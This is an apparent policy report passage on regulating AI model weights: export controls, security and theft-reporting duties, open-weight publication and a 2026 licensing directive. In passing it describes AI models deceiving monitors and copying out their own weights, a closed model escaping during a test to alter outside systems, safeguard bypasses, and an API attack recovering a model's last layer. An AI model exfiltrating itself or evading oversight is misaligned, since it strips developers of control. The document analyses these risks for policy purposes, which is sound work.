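The synthetic-data rule in 4E091 would probably not have covered these campaigns even if Commerce had enforced it. Suppose a company trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, of which 20 billion come from an American model. That is 0.05%, far below the 10% threshold, and ten passes over that data would raise it only to about 0.5%. Such data can still be valuable, because worked solutions to hard problems teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text. Several of the accused companies also publish their weights, and 4E091 did not control published weights.

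Lowering the trigger to 0.05% would catch the campaign in this example, but it would also catch an engineering firm that used a few private chatbot answers to train a small model for reading its own drawings. The agencies instead recommended that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with each other. These measures apply while the teacher model is answering, before any student weights exist. Whether the law should treat access to the teacher's answers as an export is a separate question.

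## Requiring developers to secure weights and report their theft

AI companies have a commercial reason to guard their weights even without a law. RAND, a research institute, calls weights a developer's "crown jewels" because a thief who copies them gets the benefit of everything the developer spent on data, chips and research. A legal duty to secure weights mostly requires companies to do more of what they already want to do, and it doesn't stop anyone from publishing or selling a model. This is probably why it is less disputed than other rules about weights.

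The duty is still worth having, because the developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. If someone uses a stolen model to help make a weapon, most victims will have no connection with the company. A company that considered only its own losses would spend too little on security.

### What developers have to do

California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, and must then comply with that framework. A company can therefore meet this requirement with weak security if it describes that security honestly, but it breaks the law if it promises to encrypt its weights and doesn't. Companies may redact details that would help an attacker,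 but they must keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duty from January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A New York official would therefore have a better argument against a vague framework, though neither state sets a minimum.

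The EU comes closest to listing required measures. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose another way to comply, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began.

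A company that signs the code starts by deciding which attackers it must be able to stop. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the list to include at least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

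The chapter then lists security measures. The company keeps a register of every device that holds unreleased parameters, encrypts the files, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could get access, and reviews at least every six months who still needs access. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

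One measure limits how fast data can leave through software that has access to the parameters. At one megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte file takes 23 days to send instead of 27 minutes, and even the 4-bit version takes nearly six days. The delay gives a security team a realistic chance of stopping a theft before the thief has a usable model.

The three security guidelines in the 2025 export rule's licence exception applied only to weights sent abroad. A developer that kept all its weights in Virginia had no security duty under the exception, even though thieves could have targeted it there. This limit was reasonable for an export rule, but it meant the rule could not replace a general security law.

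Both the EU code and the export rule excluded models that were weaker than the best model with published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a weaker model. The exclusion works well for general-purpose chatbots, but a model that writes worse than the best published one may still be better at designing proteins. The EU code exempts a model whose "capabilities are inferior" but doesn't specify whether all of them must be. A drafter could limit the exemption to models that are weaker in every dangerous capability.

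### When a theft becomes reportable

SB 53 requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A breach involving weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York adopted the same list of incidents but gives developers only 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

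Suppose a thief copies a whole model on March 1 and the developer finds out the next day. On November 1, somebody dies in an attack that used the copy, and the developer learns of this the same day. The developer's report would be due on November 4 in New York and on November 16 in California, more than eight months after it discovered the theft. If nobody connects the attack to the stolen copy, neither state receives a report.

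Both states also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule doesn't help much with theft, because a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone.

Another item on the same list, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore have to report immediately if a model tricked the monitoring system and copied out its own weights, but not if a person stole the same file by the same trick.

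New York's original text would have given an earlier warning of theft. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights among its examples of a safety incident. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an incident was reportable if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's test, under which a theft is reportable only after it has injured someone.

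The EU code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, and doesn't require harm. A company could argue that a harmless theft falls outside the duty, because the code adopts the AI Act's definitions wherever they exist, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The code's explicit mention of exfiltration is a good answer to this argument, but the drafters could have avoided it by giving theft its own reporting duty.

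There are some good reasons to require a report only after an injury. It keeps the number of reports small, and companies don't have to give the government sensitive information about every security failure. The second reason is weaker because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. And a report that arrives after a death is too late for officials to warn other laboratories about the same flaw or the same dishonest contractor.

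Requiring a report of any unauthorised access has the opposite problem. Suppose 200 employees at one company each open weight files five times a day, and the monitoring software wrongly flags one access in 10,000. The company would get a false alarm every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

Actual copying is a better trigger for reporting, but developers can't always prove it because an intruder may delete the logs. A law could therefore require developers to report copying that they have confirmed, or that they cannot rule out within five days of finding an intrusion.

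### A contractor who copies 5%

Suppose a developer has an unpublished 2-terabyte model that is above every compute threshold and stores it in 400 files of 5 gigabytes each. A contractor with permission to work on the files copies 20 of them, or 5%, to a personal drive, shows them to nobody and harms no one.

| Text | What triggers the duty | Deadline | The contractor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access, modification or exfiltration that causes death or injury | 15 days | No report |
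| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No report |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 (replaced) | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Arguable |
| EU code | Serious breach, including exfiltration | 5 days | Probably a report |
| 2025 export rule (removed) | Export of the weights, including some releases to foreigners in the US | Licence needed beforehand | No licence unless the drive goes abroad or the contractor is a foreigner outside the waiver |

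The developer could still face penalties in California. If it promised in its framework that an alert would go off whenever someone copied weights to a personal device, and none did, it may have failed to comply with that framework.

The contractor was also allowed to open the files, so "unauthorised access" describes the case poorly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded authorised access under a federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. A court might read SB 53 the same way. "Exfiltration" fits better once the files have left the company's systems. The EU code's phrase "unauthorised actor" also fits the contractor poorly, but its list of security measures refers to "unauthorised copying", which does describe what the contractor did.

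A report that part of a model was stolen is useful even if the stolen files don't work on their own. Twenty files out of 400 might hold five layers of a 100-layer model, and those layers alone can't answer questions. But a thief might copy a small part first to see whether anyone noticed, and 20 contractors who each took a different 5% would together have the whole model.

The model clause proposed earlier would not cover this contractor, because five layers fall below its minimum for partial copies. That minimum makes sense for export licences, but a security law should extend the clause's tampering rule, which applies to any part of a set of weights, to deliberate copying.

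### Released, unfinished and altered versions

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The better reading is that weights are unreleased until they are made public, since the act refers to unreleased weights and not to unreleased models. But most people would say that a company has released a model when customers can use it through an API, and the act itself requires developers to publish each model's "release date". If weights counted as released at that point, the weights behind a chatbot would lose their protection on launch day, even though they were still secret. The EU code avoids the question by applying its security measures until the developer makes the parameters available for download or securely deletes them.

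The state laws may not cover early checkpoints, as explained earlier. The EU code covers a model's entire life, including development before it goes on the market. Its exemption for weaker models applies to each version separately, so a developer could protect an early checkpoint less strictly but would have to tighten security as training continued.

Fine-tuned versions need protection too, particularly those without safeguards. Developers often keep a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to test what the model can do. A thief who took this version would have no safeguards to remove. The EU code's definition of a model expressly includes versions with few or no safety measures. SB 53 covers them indirectly by counting the compute used in the original training as well as the fine-tuning, which keeps such versions above its compute threshold.

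### Recovering weights from a model's answers

An attacker can sometimes work out part of a model without access to its files. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary API to recover the last layer of some of its production language models. That layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token.

A tiny version shows how this works. Suppose the internal state is two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and there are three tokens:

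$$s_1 = h_1, \quad s_2 = h_2, \quad s_3 = h_1 + h_2$$

Someone who sees enough scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. From this they can tell that the internal state has only two numbers, and they can work out how the three tokens' weights are related. They can't tell the exact weights, because a model with twice the weight on $h_1$ and an $h_1$ half as large would give the same scores. The same principle applies to a real model, but its internal state has thousands of numbers and it has many more tokens, so the attacker needs more answers and a computer.

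The attack depended on how much numerical detail the API returned about each token's score, and OpenAI and Google restricted that detail after the researchers warned them. Researchers have since recovered all the weights of small image classifiers from the classifiers' outputs. No public attack seems to have recovered the inner layers of a large production language model.

The last layer can be a large share of a model's weights. It is as large as the embeddings, which made up about 7% of the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, more than the contractor took. If a model with a trillion weights has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an internal state of 16,000 numbers, the same layer is 0.2% of the total. A reporting rule with a 5% minimum would therefore cover the attack on the smaller model but not on the larger one.

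The word "exfiltration" poses a larger problem, because an attacker can calculate numbers equivalent to the developer's weights without removing the file. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code's reference to "secure storage" clearly applies to this attack. Adding "or reconstruction" after "exfiltration" would cover it without covering distillation.

### How well companies protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and officials a common scale for security. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 routine operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 a state that has made the developer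 a top-priority target.

The scale now has a small legal role. Companies that sign the EU code must explain how their measures meet their security goal, and the European Commission cites the RAND report as an example of relevant guidance. The code's minimum, which requires protection against ten professionals and against insiders, is close to level 3.

Lisa Thiergart estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4. She stressed that nobody had said this publicly. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had strengthened the security around Claude Opus 4's weights, including limits on outgoing traffic. It aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated insiders.

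If the estimate is right, some leading developers may have been below the EU code's minimum when Thiergart gave the talk. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their security practices, but they don't have to state which RAND level they have reached or let an outsider check.

### Misuse through ordinary access

Critics can fairly object that securing weights does not stop people from misusing a model through a chat window. A criminal who persuades a chatbot to write malicious software doesn't need the weights. If such persuasion is easy, a company could meet every security duty described here while its model helped many criminals.

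The usual reply is that theft removes all the other safeguards at once. A provider can filter answers, close accounts and fix a weakness for every user on the same day. These measures don't affect a stolen copy, and the thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

Stealing the weights helps a misuser more when the misuse is large in scale. Suppose monitoring detects one harmful request in 1,000, and the provider then closes the account. A user who needs ten harmful answers has a 99% chance of getting them all, while one who needs 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Opening new accounts improves those odds, as the distillation campaigns showed, but it takes effort and leaves traces. A thief with the weights and enough chips can make millions of requests without being monitored.

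The objection is therefore strongest when the harm comes from a single dangerous answer and weakest when it comes from a long campaign of cyberattacks. It is a good reason to require developers to monitor hosted models too, but it doesn't justify dropping the requirement to secure the weights.

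## Deciding what to do about published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up the control that a security law requires it to keep. Unlike theft, publication is usually legal, but both give outsiders complete copies that nobody can get back. Lawmakers have three broad options for published weights: exempt them, require a licence before publication, or regulate the companies that host them and the people who use them.

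### After the file is public

Suppose 50,000 people download a new open-weight model in its first week. Researchers then find that the model gives working instructions for a chemical weapon, and the host website removes it. Even if 99.9% of those people delete their copies, 50 copies remain, and any of their owners can upload the model somewhere else. A rule requiring a licence for each transfer would apply to those uploads, but to enforce it, officials would have to find anonymous senders and recipients who could be in any country.

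The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes open-weight releases as irreversible, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". A government that wants to control these weights has to act before publication or control something other than the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints".

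### Published technology under US export rules

US export rules don't apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning material that the public can get and is free to pass on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. This exclusion is much older than large language models, and it lets scientists publish papers without asking for a licence. A note to entry 4E091, the 2025 export control on weights, applied the same principle by excluding any model whose parameters were published.

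Under the exclusion, a developer could have posted a covered model for the whole world to download, including military laboratories in China, without a licence. Yet it would have needed a licence to send the same file to one Brazilian hospital group, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded published weights from its controls because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups use open-weight models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the best translation applications on them. The exclusion also had little effect in January 2025, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both judgements depended on the state of the technology at the time.

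Drafters who borrow the word "published" should check which licence conditions it allows. Meta's Llama licences let people share the weights but require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. This requirement is probably a limit on use, so the weights would still count as published. They would probably not count as published if the licence let only approved researchers download and share them.

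The principle has exceptions. The export rules still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could add weights to these exceptions, but the gun files still circulate widely despite the rules, and a control on publishing weights would face free-speech objections in court.

### Waiting for evidence

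In its 2024 report on open-weight models, NTIA found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting them, and too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor them instead, in three steps:

1. Collect evidence. For each risk, such as help with biological weapons, officials choose measurable indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.
2. Evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds, and by tracking how far open models trail closed ones.
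3. Act if the added risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The options range from requiring platforms to remove particular weights to banning all public access to a model, including through an API.

NTIA treated closed models as an early warning because they usually reach a capability first. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time before open models catch up. If a closed model passes a test for dangerous biology capabilities in January and open models trail by six months, the government has until about July to act. After that, a restriction can't remove the capability from circulation.

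Six months is very short for a government. An ordinary US regulation with a public comment period often takes more than a year, although Commerce can issue export rules without asking for comments first. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond effectively to many of these risks. Monitoring first was a sensible answer to weak evidence, but it works only if the agency has testers and legal powers ready before a threshold is crossed.

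### The EU's narrower exemption

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that meets the publication conditions described earlier and releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption applies only to models with an open licence. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or limit the number of users, so the Llama condition would probably disqualify a model. Developers who charge for a model can also lose the exemption.

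The most important limit is that models with systemic risk get no exemption. A developer that publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties to test it and report serious incidents as one that keeps its weights private. Some of these duties are hard to carry out once other people are running their own copies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor misuse after an open release and encourages them to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

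The EU's approach fits the risks better than the American exclusion did, because developers lose the exemption when their models become powerful. But developers still make the final decision about publishing, since the exemption does not require them to ask permission first, even for a model with systemic risk.

### China's near-automatic licences

China's draft export controls would require a licence to release restricted AI technology as open source, but the licence would be automatic, so in most cases developers could export as soon as they filed. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained the plan in an interview carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

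Requiring a licence is useful even if officials always grant it, because the developer has to file before releasing the model, so the government learns about the release while it could still stop it. This is the main advantage over the American exclusion, which gave Commerce no notice. The ministries could also make the licence harder to get without creating a new procedure.

The plan has a security gap. The draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted techniques for finding software vulnerabilities, but the spokesperson described the automatic licence as covering open-source AI technology generally. Unless the final rules make an exception, a developer could apparently get that licence to publish a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. The licence presumably wouldn't cover AI that writes malicious code on its own, because the draft would ban its export.

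The temporary registration duty described earlier is also awkward for open releases. An open-source licence arguably licenses the technology to everyone in the world. Exporters have to name a recipient, but a free public download has no single recipient.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models at any time, but has so far judged the releases worth the risk because they spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and undercut American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because the state already monitors domestic internet use closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A model that made cyberattacks on Chinese targets much easier could change it.

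The table compares three models published under a fully open licence. The first has 200 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The other two are Model A and Model B from the earlier examples. Model A has 2.2 trillion parameters and took 1.9 × 10^25 operations, and Model B has 500 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Small model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
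| Entry 4E091 (removed) | No control | No control | No control |
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties |
| China's draft | No licence, unless in the global top ten | Near-automatic licence | Near-automatic licence |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but no duty to secure published weights |

### How a published model can free a closed one

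Because entry 4E091 also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, every strong open release raised the threshold for control. It didn't matter who published the model, so a company in Hangzhou could have ended the licence requirement for an American company's weights. Since nobody can withdraw a published model, the threshold could never fall.

In the preamble, the bureau described this exclusion as a comparison of how powerful the models are, but the regulation compared numbers of training operations, which can give the opposite answer. The regulation excluded a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks.

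Suppose the best published model scores 70 on the benchmarks, and officials decide that a model this good takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. One laboratory has a closed model that scores 75 and took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. Another laboratory used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that scores 65.

| Closed model | Operations | Score | Test in the preamble | Test in the regulation |
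|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient laboratory | 1.5 × 10^26 | 75 | Controlled | Excluded |
| Inefficient laboratory | 2.5 × 10^26 | 65 | Excluded | Controlled |

The regulation would have controlled the weaker model but not the stronger one. The figure also depended on whose training methods officials assumed. If they had asked how many operations the efficient laboratory would need to score 70, the figure might have been 1.2 × 10^26, and both closed models would have been controlled.

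Applying this rule required first measuring a model's capability, even though the rule's main attraction was that compute is easy to count. Exporters could classify their own models, using guidance on the bureau's website or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to decide. An exporter that classifies its own model has a reason to choose benchmarks on which the model does badly.

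A simpler rule would compare models by their test results and have the agency publish the name and scores of the current best open model. The agency would still need to choose the tests, but exporters wouldn't have to estimate how much compute a hypothetical model needs.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long such a control would last. If open models trail by six months, the control would stop applying to a new closed model about six months after its release.

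Earlier estimates of the gap varied widely. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

The most careful recent estimate is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It found that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in AISI's tests of models released from January to September 2025.

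AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need a security expert with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The researchers then compared each model's release date with that of the closed model whose results were most similar. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

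A second test measured longer attacks, in which the models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was already behind the leaders, so V4-Pro trailed the leaders by more than seven months on this test. AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

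The institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks also had no defenders, which matters for judging real danger but less for comparing models on the same test.

A newer test shows that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models. The Decoder reports that AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The scores don't give a new estimate of how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

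The two findings are compatible. AISI's method can only measure the gap for capabilities that an open model has already reached. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. If the first open model to match Mythos Preview appears in January 2027, the gap for that level of capability will have been nine months.

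Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, puts the general gap at about six months and expects it to stay there. That seems a reasonable figure for planning, but a law shouldn't depend on the gap staying the same.

### The dispute of 2026

The debate over open weights intensified in the summer of 2026. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that some Trump administration officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls would be an odd tool, since the files originate in China and Americans download them. A rule against hosting or using the models in the United States would better fit the apparent aim.

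More than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter on July 24 opposing premature restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face among them. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both sell access to closed models, but Anthropic did not. The letter asks officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying, though it doesn't mention China. It concedes that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

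Hess reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (August 2026) that open-weight models from US companies were exempt from the administration's new voluntary safety review, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Tech Brew reported that the review covers the cyber abilities of closed "state-of-the-art" models. MacCarthy believes the exemption also covers Chinese open models, but outsiders cannot check this while the framework is secret.

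The exemption partly fits NTIA's advice, because testing closed models gives early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. Exempting every open-weight model gives up this testing, which is the only kind that can still influence the decision to publish.

### Whether testing an open model is pointless

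One likely reason for the exemption, according to Tech Brew, is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after the government has reviewed it. This is a serious objection to reviewing open models. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested were very weak even when left in place. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the researchers simply asked again. The evaluation of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work at all.

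Officials can test a model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in 2025, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, then compared it with other models. They found that another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level, and concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

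Comparing each new model with existing open models can miss risk that builds up across many developers' releases. If ten releases in a row each make a dangerous task 5% easier than the one before, the last makes it about 63% easier than at the start, though every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. A regulator can avoid this by comparing new models with those that were public on a fixed date.

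MacCarthy also argues for testing open models because they can do harm without a malicious user. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would not make such an accident less likely. Most businesses that download the model will leave its safeguards in place, so better safeguards would protect them and the people their systems affect.

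MacCarthy is less convincing in arguing that closed models have the same problem because people can remove their safeguards through fine-tuning. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and a provider can screen the examples or close the service, while the publisher of an open-weight model can't do either.

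### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous models could work because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The US government can regulate all of these companies. A ban would not stop everyone, but it would push the models out of ordinary business use and into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

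Controlling who runs published weights is more plausible for large models than for small ones. At 4 bits per weight, Model A takes up 1.1 terabytes and needs at least 14 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs $28 an hour. Many criminals could afford that, but they would have to rent from a company, and a law could require that company to know its customers. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and runs on a good laptop, where no cloud company sees it.

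Platforms would also need to recognise disguised copies. The weight-comparison tools described earlier could help with casual re-uploads, but a determined person can defeat many of them. Cloud companies have a harder problem, because they don't normally inspect the files that customers store, and many businesses would object if they started.

Gomes argues that restrictions may make matters worse by pushing users towards foreign providers and unmonitored computers. The evidence is mostly indirect. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in under a year, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade controls, but the first is about chips and the second mostly about hosted chatbots, so they don't show how many people would evade a ban on particular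 weights.

Gomes would instead build safeguards into the hardware, such as chips that can prove what they are running and that limit large unapproved jobs. This would work even when the weights are public. But the chips already in use don't have these features, and governments would have to agree on common rules for new ones. Until then, the proposal doesn't settle what to do about a dangerous model that a developer wants to publish next month.

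### The case for leaving open weights alone

Research is a strong reason for an exemption, because some safety work requires studying what happens inside a model, which researchers can't do without its weights. AISI's own staff use open-weight models for this. The industry letter also suggests that open models may be safer because many people can inspect and repair them, as with open-source software. That comparison is limited, because a person misusing a model has every reason to keep the old version, while the owners of a web server want to install a fix when programmers release one.

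Open weights also keep prices down. AISI calculated that a long cyber test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A small company that can adapt a cheap open model doesn't have to pay for a leading closed one for routine work, but attackers benefit from low prices too.

The best argument for open weights may be independence from a few providers. Khawam describes how the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Businesses that had built services on the models lost access overnight, which would not have happened if they had been running downloaded weights on their own computers.

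This matters even more in countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. For many other countries, an open-weight model small enough to run on ordinary servers is the only advanced AI that a foreign company or government can't switch off.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models have no "kill switch" but thinks banning them would be a mistake because it would leave the world market to China. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also argues that the US and China would find it easier to agree on common safety standards if both published leading models.

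The money in Hedlin's plan could improve the models that most people use. It would do less about deliberate misuse, because a criminal could still choose the least safe model available. The plan also depends on researchers finding safeguards that users can't remove. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, such safeguards will probably resist only a certain amount of tampering.

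### Acting before publication

The case for control depends on publication being permanent. A government can't correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous model, whereas if it wrongly delays a harmless one by three months, researchers and companies lose three months of use. This is a good reason to check the most capable models first, but it doesn't justify a general ban, since most open-weight models add little to what criminals can already download.

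Delaying a release is useful even if another developer will publish a similar model later, but not if an equally dangerous model is already public. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses. If the next developer with a comparable model is four months behind, holding back the first release gives hospitals and banks up to four more months to repair their software.

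Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers release more of a model as they show that it is safe. They leave room for choices between full publication and complete secrecy, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers. A legislature that wanted a light version of this could require testing and notice:

> Before publishing a covered model's weights, a developer shall make a serious attempt to remove the model's safeguards and then test it. If the model exceeds every comparison model in a listed dangerous capability, the developer shall give the agency the test results 60 days before publication. The comparison models are those whose weights were public on a date the agency sets.

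Developers could immediately publish models that add no listed danger, and a sensible threshold for "covered model" would exempt small developers from the rule. The clause doesn't let the agency forbid publication. A legislature that wants the agency to have that power has to grant it separately, and in the United States it has to expect a constitutional challenge. Without that power, the agency could still warn defenders, ask the developer to wait, or prepare duties for the platforms and cloud companies that will host the model.

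The clause applies only to developers within the legislature's jurisdiction, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An American law could require platforms and cloud companies to ask for the same test results before hosting a foreign model. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to test, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the weights from a server abroad.

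## Deciding whether use of a hosted model counts as an export

In its January 2025 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately controlled where weights are stored but not hosted access to them. In the preamble, the bureau promised "no new restrictions" on use through apps and APIs.

Older export rules still applied. One requires Americans to get a licence before supporting military-intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries, even if they export nothing.

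In June 2026, the Commerce Department went much further by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or releasing two new models to any foreigner. Anthropic understood this to include ordinary use through a website or an API.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

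On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, an article on the trade site Cyber Security News, lists the activities covered: sending a model out of the United States, sending it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a "foreign person" inside the United States.

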